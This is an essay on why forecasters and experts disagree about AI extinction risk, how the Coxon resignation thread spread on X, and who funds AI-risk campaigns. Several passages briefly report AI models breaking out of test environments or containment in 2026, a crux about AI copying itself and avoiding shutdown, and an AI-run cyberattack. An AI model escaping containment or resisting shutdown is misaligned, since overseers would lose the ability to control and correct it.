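| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Some catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |
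| AI causes such a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The figures for AI in the last column come from the AI specialists. After months of discussion, their estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others.

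At least one of the tournament's short-term questions now has an answer. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute later reported that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups expected much slower progress, especially the superforecasters. As with Pinker's trophies, this is a reason to trust their forecasts of AI's abilities less, but it is only weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

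### Eight weeks with the other side

The tournament covered nuclear war, pandemics and much else, so participants could spend only part of their time on AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on questions they have agreed to investigate. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse of civilisation that leaves very few survivors) by 2100.

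Participants read background material, made forecasts, and talked online and in video calls. The organisers told them to look for cruxes, especially events before 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI experts | 11 AI experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
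| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap narrowed by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Persuasion may not have caused even this change, since many participants said their estimates had changed for other reasons. The institute had also picked people who strongly disagreed, and people with unusually high or low estimates often give less extreme ones when asked again. No comparison group made the same forecasts without meeting the other side.

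The project does make a few popular explanations of the disagreement less likely. Participants didn't lack time, since most spent far longer on the subject than the five minutes Field's respondents spent on short passages. They also understood each other, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. And they hardly disagreed about whether very capable AI is coming this century.

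They did disagree about four other things: how soon AI will be far better than people at everything that matters, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everybody, and how well society will respond to the danger. All four are forecasts or claims about causes, the types that dominated in the podcast study. The question of how hard it is to kill everybody is also close to the fourth step on Pinker's list.

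The groups also differed in what they counted as evidence. The sceptics thought that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needs very strong support, and that the world usually changes more slowly than people expect. They weren't much impressed by theoretical arguments, but said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would impress them.

### Why a good crux closes so little of the gap

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Finding them would worry the sceptics, while a negative result would reassure the concerned group because it would mean several more years of progress without those abilities. But participants' answers implied that one of the strongest cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of roughly 20.

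An example with invented numbers shows why this figure is so low.

| | Chance of a positive finding | Estimate of catastrophe after a positive finding | Estimate after a negative finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 60% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Sceptic | 30% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

Each person's possible future estimates, weighted by probability, have to average to their present one. For the concerned person, that is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 20%. For the sceptic, it is 0.3 × 0.3% + 0.7 × 0.04%, or about 0.12%. If either expected their estimate to rise or fall on average, they should adjust it now.

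A negative finding would shrink the gap between the two estimates from about 20 points to 12.5. A positive finding would widen it to almost 25, because the concerned person's estimate would rise by 5 points and the sceptic's by less than a fifth of a point. The sceptic, who expects a negative finding, predicts that the gap will shrink by almost 4 points on average, while the concerned person expects it to shrink by less than a tenth of a point.

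Percentage points also understate how much the sceptic would learn. A sceptic who went from 0.12% to 0.3% would think the danger two and a half times as likely as before. They could reasonably want governments to spend much more on preventing it, even though the change would barely show on a chart from 0 to 100%.

The two groups also tended to choose different cruxes. The concerned participants cared most about alignment and progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that actually tried to gain power in harmful ways. Many public arguments probably fail for this reason. A safety researcher may spend a whole thread on an alignment result that would have changed their own mind but gives a sceptic no reason to change theirs.

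### Is a mapped disagreement a result?

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the institute's later journal article, has a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration, and the project's final estimates support that modest description. But it isn't obvious how far the participants should have moved. If a person at 20% and a person at 0.12% respect each other equally, they could average their probabilities and both say about 10%, or take the geometric mean of their odds and both say about 1.7%. These answers are too far apart for "meeting in the middle" to be much of a standard. And if one group was already right, its members did well not to move.

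How far people's estimates move would also be a misleading measure of success on its own. A charming speaker can persuade two groups to agree on the wrong answer. Someone has improved their reasoning if, after 80 hours with the other side, they have learned to state its case accurately and can name an observation that would change their mind, even if their estimate stays the same.

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes how seriously some sceptics take AI risk over the next 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a similar 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being in that period. The sceptics spread the danger over centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. Spread evenly, the sceptics' 30% would be about 3.5% per century, far more than the 0.12%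 chance they gave an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 30% covers a wider range of harms, which explains part of the gap, so the groups agree more about AI's long-term dangers than about extinction.

Both groups have a reason to want governments to build institutions that can supervise AI over the long term, but only the concerned group has a strong reason to treat the next few years as an emergency. Two officials who knew this could negotiate about which measures have small enough downsides to take now, without first agreeing on a p(doom).

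The project had only 22 participants, and staff at its funder and members of the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. A different group might produce different cruxes. Participants also had to predict what would change their minds, and people may be bad at this. When the evidence arrives, a sceptic can dismiss the test as unrealistic, and a worried expert can decide that the dangerous ability is just taking longer to appear.

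That is easier to test now than in 2023. The OpenAI model that broke containment in July 2026 is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics said would change their minds, although one incident doesn't show that an AI can reliably copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates and compare the answers with what they said they would do.

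## What happens to an argument as it spreads on social media?

As an argument about AI risk spreads, it tends to get shorter and more alarming, and people increasingly judge it by who is making it. Experiments support parts of this, though most concern party politics and found small effects on opinions. The biggest case in the AI debate so far is Jacob Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026. Many retellings got it wrong, but it prompted senior people at AI companies to state publicly how worried they were.

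### How a claim loses its conditions

According to Coxon, AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The headline on Forlini's article turned this report of other people's beliefs into Coxon's own claim that AI could kill everybody by 2030. Two days after the thread, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rebutted a third version, that AI will kill everybody, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026).

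Careful reporters also drop the conditions attached to a claim. Evan Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, called this close to the 10% that a typical researcher gave in a 2022 survey when asked about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's claim is much stronger, because the survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

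The best experiment on this process was about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and did not involve AI or social media. For *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier gave people articles about triclosan's benefits and harms. Each reader told a second person about it, who told a third, and so on through chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different chains ended with different stories. People's sense of how dangerous triclosan was got passed on more reliably than the facts, because they changed the message to fit what they already thought.

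Claims lose their conditions quickly as they spread, even if most people repeat them carefully. Suppose each person who retells a claim has an 80% chance of keeping a particular condition, such as "within a decade". After five retellings, about 33% of the versions would still include it (0.8⁵).

A repost on X keeps the original words, but people usually repost only one part of a thread. Coxon's most important proposal was in the sixth of his seven posts, where he wrote that preventing a race might require costly actions, such as a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities. Someone who saw only the first post would learn that he was alarmed, but not what he proposed.

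### Does X favour anger and alarm?

The ranking code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023 shows how a feed can favour provocative posts without anyone intending it. The code predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5.

Suppose a calm post has a 4% chance of getting a like from a user and a 0.2% chance of getting a reply. Ignoring other reactions, it scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.047. A provocative post with half the chance of a like but a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.145, about three times as much. However, the code subtracted heavily from the scores of posts that users were likely to report, so provocative posts didn't always score higher. X has since changed the system.

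In early 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues showed about 800 Twitter users the posts that the platform's algorithm had picked for them, along with the newest posts from accounts they followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). Among the political posts, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Users didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked, which suggests that people react to things they would rather not see.

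Two field experiments measured what this does to people:

- Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Moving hostile political posts down made users about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made users about 2 points colder.
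- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm moved people towards conservative positions on several issues. Switching it off didn't move them back, apparently because they kept following the accounts it had shown them. Neither change significantly affected how people felt about the other party.

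The two results don't conflict. The first experiment moved only hostile posts, while the second changed the whole feed.

The evidence about wording is less reliable. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, examined about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame", was associated with about 20% more retweets. But Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, found that this model predicted retweets no better than an absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z. Angry moral language probably does help a post spread, but the 20% estimate is unreliable.

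None of these researchers tested posts about AI risk. A feed that rewards reactions would presumably favour "AI will kill us all" and "doomers are frauds" over "perhaps 5%, with great uncertainty", but that is a guess. Such a feed could also affect people's opinions about AI more than their opinions about politics, because most Americans have felt strongly about the two parties for years, while many have only just started thinking about AI.

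### Rude replies and slow corrections

The best-known experiment on rude comments, *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), tested reactions to a new technology. Anderson, Brossard and colleagues had 1,183 Americans read a balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill germs. The comments underneath made similar points for everyone, but some participants saw versions with insults. The insults widened the gap in worry between people who already supported nanotechnology and people who didn't, but they didn't make the average reader more worried.

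The nanosilver study is closer to the AI debate than the studies of party politics are, but its subject was obscure and the comments came from strangers. Many people who argue about AI risk already know which side LeCun or Yudkowsky is on. An insult from either man might affect readers more than a stranger's would, or it might affect them less because they expect it.

A polite and accurate reply can still fail if few people see it. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that people were 70% more likely to retweet false ones than true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues thought this was partly because the false stories were more surprising. Corrections are usually less surprising than the mistakes they correct, so they may spread less too, though the study didn't test this directly.

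Corrections can spread slowly, even on a simple fact such as how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. *Scoop* (2026) reports that he told Axios on 9 September that he had spent four months there. Three days later, the journalist Kat Tenbarge still wrote in *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) that he had reportedly worked there for about six weeks, "or at most a few months". Marcus thought the false claims about Coxon's time there might have come from an inaccurate AI-written profile, which would be a small example of AI making the argument about AI worse.

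There is less evidence that bots had much influence. In a related dispute, X claimed that a Chinese bot farm was turning Americans against data centres. A Clemson University researcher searched for the posts and found 59 accounts, 90 posts and no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash*. The number of fake accounts is therefore a poor measure of their influence.

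### Labels replace positions, and some people leave

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures are 61% and 44%. The danger is the same for both groups, so some people are probably taking their view from their political side. Social media may have contributed, but so may AI companies' relations with the Trump administration, or events offline.

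Labels can also hide agreement. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans trusted AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. By August 2026, trust had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. A person's party is therefore a better guide to their trust in AI than to their views on regulating it.

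Most of the experiments concern American politics. That used to be a good reason not to apply their results to AI risk, but it is becoming a weaker one as AI risk becomes a partisan issue.

If arguments become hostile, people who dislike hostility may stop posting. In a 2023 survey of scientists by *Nature*, more than half said they had cut their time on X in the previous six months, and just under 7% had left. No one has shown that those who left were more careful than those who stayed, and few of them worked on AI. The Coxon thread is a partial counterexample, because Coxon had never posted before, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, and several of his colleagues then spoke up.

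### What Coxon wrote, and who he was

Coxon had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but thought they must build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He also wrote that executives tone down their fears when they speak to the press, and he urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

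People immediately argued about his credentials, with some understating them and others overstating them. Some critics said he had spent only six weeks at Anthropic, while Fortune ran an Associated Press report, Huamani's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), under a headline that wrongly gave him three years there. The report itself correctly divided the three years between OpenAI and Anthropic, and PBS published it under an accurate headline. Another site overstated his seniority in the title of *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears* (2026), while some critics called him entry-level. Marcus, who thinks the extinction claim is absurd, defended him against the entry-level label because he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

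He spent three years at two companies, training models rather than working on making them safe. That is long enough to learn what colleagues say about extinction, but it doesn't make him an expert on whether they are right. Marcus drew much the same distinction and complained that the media rarely do.

Coxon's motives were also easier to check than his critics implied. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he had nothing to gain by making the company look powerful, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

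The thread left out the most informative thing he said, which he told Axios. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. That is a forecast, and people can reasonably disagree about a forecast without anyone lying. But readers of "neither company is acting responsibly" could easily think he had witnessed something specific.

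### Why this thread and not the earlier ones?

By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That is about one repost per 1,000 views. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), though The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry* put its total above 7 million.

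These numbers are views, and X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can be counted several times. The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That would equal more than 80% of the 125 million people who used X's mobile app on a typical day in January.

The message was hardly new, so something else must explain the difference. There are several plausible explanations:

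- **Endorsement.** Hubinger agreed within hours and added a number. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Paddo thinks this turned one man's claim into a disclosure.
- **Timing.** OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of test environments that summer, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the thread. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres, with 64% telling Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly wasn't a good thing.
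- **Preparation.** *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before the thread, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. This is normal for somebody who wants attention, and it doesn't make the claims false.
- **Luck.** In what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran call an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they keep hearing it because it seems plausible. This can happen to true and false claims alike.

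Engagement ranking surely helped the thread spread, since a first-time poster can't have had many followers. But nobody can tell how much it helped without X's own data. Leike's and Sharma's posts went through ranked feeds too, so anyone who credits X's algorithm with making the thread go viral has to explain why it didn't do the same for those posts.

### What company heads and politicians did

Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, according to paddo. In his essay the day before, he shared Coxon's concern about AI systems improving themselves. But he wrote that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", while Coxon thought a temporary halt to improving capabilities might be necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

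Politicians also reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill he was already working on to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. These statements and proposals show that politicians had noticed the thread, but not that it had changed any law.

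The public argument had still progressed since 2023. That spring, the economist Joshua Gans complained in *The discourse about AI is weirdly terrible* that experts on Twitter were mostly exchanging beliefs and credentials. He wrote that a useful debate about regulation should address whether there is a problem, whether it needs a collective solution, and whether anyone knows a solution that would work. He thought the experts were stuck on the first question. Amodei and Coxon largely agreed about the problem, so they could argue about the solution. Many others, including Marcus, still disputed the problem itself.

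### Did anyone understand more?

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that some of the most extreme views of the risk were the ones that reached the masses, because "fear sells". He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and biological disasters are worth debating. He thinks Coxon was sincere and that scapegoating him was useless.

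The other view is that the debate was overdue, because the public should know if senior staff believe their product could kill everyone, even if the staff are wrong. Marcus liked that the thread revealed what people at the two companies were thinking. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called Hubinger's reply the first time someone senior had been honest about the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct.

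I think both views are largely right, because they concern different facts. The thread was good evidence about what lab staff believe but poor evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. The six tests help separate these two questions.

The argument became a little more precise, mainly because of Hubinger's estimate. Lambert, who disagrees with him, praised him for being clear about the outcome. But neither Hubinger nor Coxon showed how AI would kill everyone.

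Some implicit premises were made explicit, though mostly away from X. One was the forecast that companies racing each other will cut corners. Lambert identified another, that AI will help build better AI, accelerating progress until nobody can monitor it. He expects slower progress because people, organisations and computing power will remain bottlenecks. Researchers can study this disagreement by measuring how much AI speeds up research. Lambert made his argument in a newsletter, which almost certainly reached far fewer people than the thread.

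Social media has a poor record of correcting errors. People were still repeating the wrong tenure days after Coxon had corrected it. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) compared the episode to a prank from his student days, when he and some friends told a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading. People panicked, and the pranksters couldn't calm them down. The comparison is unfair to Coxon, who believed his warning, but it does show how hard it is to take back an alarm.

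There is little sign that people changed their minds for good reasons. Sanders was already writing his bill, and Amodei had been warning about AI for years. Endorsements from Hubinger and Marks are some evidence, but they count for less than two independent opinions because both work at the same company. Lambert thinks many people at the labs, especially at Anthropic, no longer understand how things look from outside.

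Polls can't easily show what bystanders learned, because pollsters asked different questions. The table draws on a YouGov survey for Yahoo News, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026); a poll of registered voters in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*; and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| When | What people told the pollster | Share |
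|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026, after the thread | They are somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The last two rows don't show that the thread nearly tripled the fear of extinction. Read the same way, the first two rows would mean that fear halved in the eight months before the thread, which probably didn't happen. People can also be concerned about something they think unlikely. The headline of Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), about a Politico poll, was a greater exaggeration. In what was apparently the same poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI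 could destroy humanity* (2026), but people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

On the one question Quinnipiac repeated, 53% in September thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That question isn't about extinction, but the result is evidence against a general collapse of confidence in AI. Asked which worried them more, 52% of the public chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. AI researchers in the UCL survey also put misuse first.

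The thread clearly got attention, including from people who had been ignoring the subject. Before it, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank it. Asking them again would show whether the attention lasted. Reading the warnings could also be unpleasant. Molly Kinder, who researches AI's effect on jobs, saw them just after dropping her children off at school. She told Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, that she reacted "as a mother", not as a policy expert. Her reaction makes sense, but a frightened parent who doesn't know what would increase or reduce the danger has learned only that there is something to fear.

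More attention doesn't necessarily bring knowledge. Even before the thread, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. But the Rutgers researchers found a gap between what people knew and what they thought they knew. A better test of the thread would be to ask people who saw it whether Coxon had witnessed safety violations at Anthropic, what he wanted governments to do, and what chance of extinction the median researcher gives.

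The range of researchers' opinions was represented worst. Most of the early coverage featured Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him. Sceptics such as Marcus and Lambert answered within two days, but no viral post expressed the view of the median researcher, who thinks extinction is unlikely and still wants more safety research.

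## How can a reader tell bad faith from honest disagreement?

In the weeks after Coxon's resignation thread, critics said billionaires and AI companies were paying for the alarm, and people worried about AI said the industry was paying for the criticism. Both sides had some evidence about funding. But knowing who funds a message doesn't show whether the speaker believes it, let alone whether it is true.

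### Error, noise, interest and bad faith

People often accuse an opponent of bad faith when they have found only a mistake or a financial interest.

An error is a false claim that the speaker believes. DailyAI, a news site, wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, had joined the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but neither signed it. The mistake makes them look more supportive of a pause than they were, but nothing suggests the writer knew the claim was false.

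Noise carries no information about the question, even when it is sincere. A speaker has an interest if they stand to gain or lose by what other people believe. Bad faith means claiming to seek or tell the truth while arguing with another aim, for example by knowingly misstating an opponent's view.

The same claim can be an error, self-interested, made in bad faith, or noise. Suppose someone posts that AI companies talk about extinction only to sell their products. If the claim is false and the author believes it, it is an error. If the author owns shares in a competitor, they also have an interest. If the author knows it is false, they are arguing in bad faith. If they paste it under 500 unrelated posts, the repeats are noise. Readers can often check whether a claim is false and sometimes whether the author has an interest, but they can rarely see what the author believes.

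### When does a motive matter?

The arguer's motive doesn't refute an argument that readers can check for themselves. For example, the coffee robot's expected score is 1 − *p* whether Russell or a lobbyist calculates it.

Motives matter more for testimony that readers can't check, such as an executive's statement that secret tests of a new model gave alarming results. Suppose a reader starts out 20% confident that the model is dangerous. With invented numbers, the statement should affect them like this:

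| Who makes the statement | Chance of making it if the model is dangerous | Chance of making it if it isn't | Reader's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing at stake | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Someone who gains from alarm | 90% | 45% | 33% |
| Someone who loses from alarm | 40% | 1% | 91% |

In the second row, for example, the odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and double to 0.5, which is a confidence of 33%. The speaker's interest makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the reader should still be a little more worried than before, so it would be a mistake to treat the warning as proof of safety.

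Deciding which row applies is the hard part. An AI company's warning might impress investors or win it favourable rules, but it might also frighten customers or lead to a ban.

### LeCun's charge of regulatory capture

The best-known accusation against people who warn about AI began as a reply to another accusation. On 29 October 2023, Max Tegmark wrote on X that arguments for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun, who then worked at Meta, answered that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying". His post, reproduced on the forum page *Regulate Us!*, accused them of attempting regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted to shape regulation to serve their companies. He also wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research, and that their success would leave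 a few companies in control of AI.

Two days later, LeCun told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" the companies, according to Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He did not accuse the academics of lying. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, went further and said that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open-source models.

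Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. This is good evidence that he is sincere and that companies didn't simply invent the worry. But his sincerity doesn't answer LeCun, because a sincere person can help a lobbyist by accident. Hassabis denied seeking capture. Bengio told Business Insider that LeCun couldn't know there was no danger, because "nobody knows". Bengio also ranked the concentration of power as the second-biggest problem, after existential risk, so he shared much of LeCun's concern about a few companies controlling AI.

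Whether a rule would help big companies depends on its wording. Suppose a law requires a safety audit that costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. Such a law would protect the large company even if everyone who voted for it sincerely feared extinction. If the law exempts companies that earn less than $500 million, the small company pays nothing and the accusation of regulatory capture fails. Anyone who makes that accusation should therefore be able to name the proposal and the clause that would shut competitors out.

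LeCun's general charge, which he has repeated for three years, was vaguer than that. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, he told a worried senator in a post, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also called the studies behind such warnings "dubious", which is a more useful criticism because a reader can ask what is wrong with them. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he later said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal".

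He also had an interest at stake, because Meta was giving away its models when he made the original charge, and rules against open models would have hurt the company. Four months earlier he had signed a letter with business executives that challenged the EU's planned AI rules, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News. These interests don't make his worry about concentrated power wrong. French Tech Journal noted that Meta has since "clammed up" and that Chinese labs now lead in open models, so open models can lose their American backers even without a ban.

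### Who pays for the two campaigns?

By 2026 the accusations had spread well beyond researchers. The Decoder reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", and Fortune (2026) reported in August that he was still doing so. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon had alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The advocates called this an attempt to intimidate critics. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar claim about organisations that publish warnings. On the left, Talking Points Memo's editor, Josh Marshall, was also suspicious. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he found it bizarre that an industry would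 call its product both essential and quite likely to exterminate us.

It is partly true that AI money pays for warnings, and also that it pays for the campaign against regulation. Both sides have super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections.

| | Against strict regulation | For stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Main network | Leading the Future | Public First |
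| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million |
| Spent by all AI-focused super PACs on that side by 6 November 2026 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

These figures come from Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*. The last figure includes groups that have little to do with Anthropic or with extinction. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, draws on teachers' unions and AI workers and wants to make the industry's money a political liability.

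The donors are easiest to verify in the committees' own filings. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers August to December 2025 and lists $50.1 million in contributions. Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm gave $25 million, the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. The investment firm and the Brockmans therefore provided 99.8% of the money. On the other side, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

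The totals a group announces are less reliable. In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026), but by mid-year the tracker Citation Needed counted $75.8 million in the network's three super PACs. The gap could come from gifts to an affiliated nonprofit or from pledges, which can fall through. Brockman, for example, told OpenAI's staff that he no longer planned to give a second $25 million (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

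Some of the spending is hard to trace. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, and the super PACs deny wrongdoing. Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit, Public First Action, which then supports super PACs, so those super PACs' filings may not show the original donors either. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats OpenAI, Anthropic and the investors as one industry that has given over $180 million to political groups, and argues that it is drowning out everyone else.

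The money explains why certain advertisements exist, but not why researchers hold their views. Hinton left Google in 2023 and LeCun wrote his Terminator article in 2019, years before either network was spending on elections. Donors at the same company also back different sides. OpenAI's president funded the campaign against strict rules, while some of its staff gave to groups that want them.

### Is the alarm a corporate plot?

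Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* answers several versions of the accusation at once. Some people say that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, others that they want to distract from present harms, and others that they want regulatory capture. He calls all of these stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons:

- Experts with no ties to AI companies are just as concerned as those who have them.
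- The company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.
- Such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

Grace's surveys found worry about AI risk widespread among researchers who are mostly academics, which is enough to refute the idea that companies invented it. Some people who left companies also gave up money to speak. Alexander notes that Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

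But "just as concerned" is a comparison, and Alexander doesn't compare the two groups. The interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger are slight evidence that academics are less concerned, since they were more sceptical of explosive AI growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff might be more worried because they see more, because worried people apply for those jobs, or because their colleagues influence them, and none of these explanations involves a plot.

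The record of leaders' earlier statements is stronger, at least for Amodei. Alexander cites a 62-page discussion of AI risk from October 2013 in which Amodei took part, two years before OpenAI existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

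The 2013 discussion is hard to explain as a scheme to protect a company founded in 2021, so Amodei's fear is probably sincere. His company's interests may still affect which rules he supports, because a sincere person choosing between two reasonable safety laws may find more merit in the one that hurts competitors.

The same defence works for LeCun, although his critics rarely apply it. He says much the same about AI risk now, after leaving Meta, as he did in 2019. That suggests he wasn't just defending his employer, though he now runs his own AI company.

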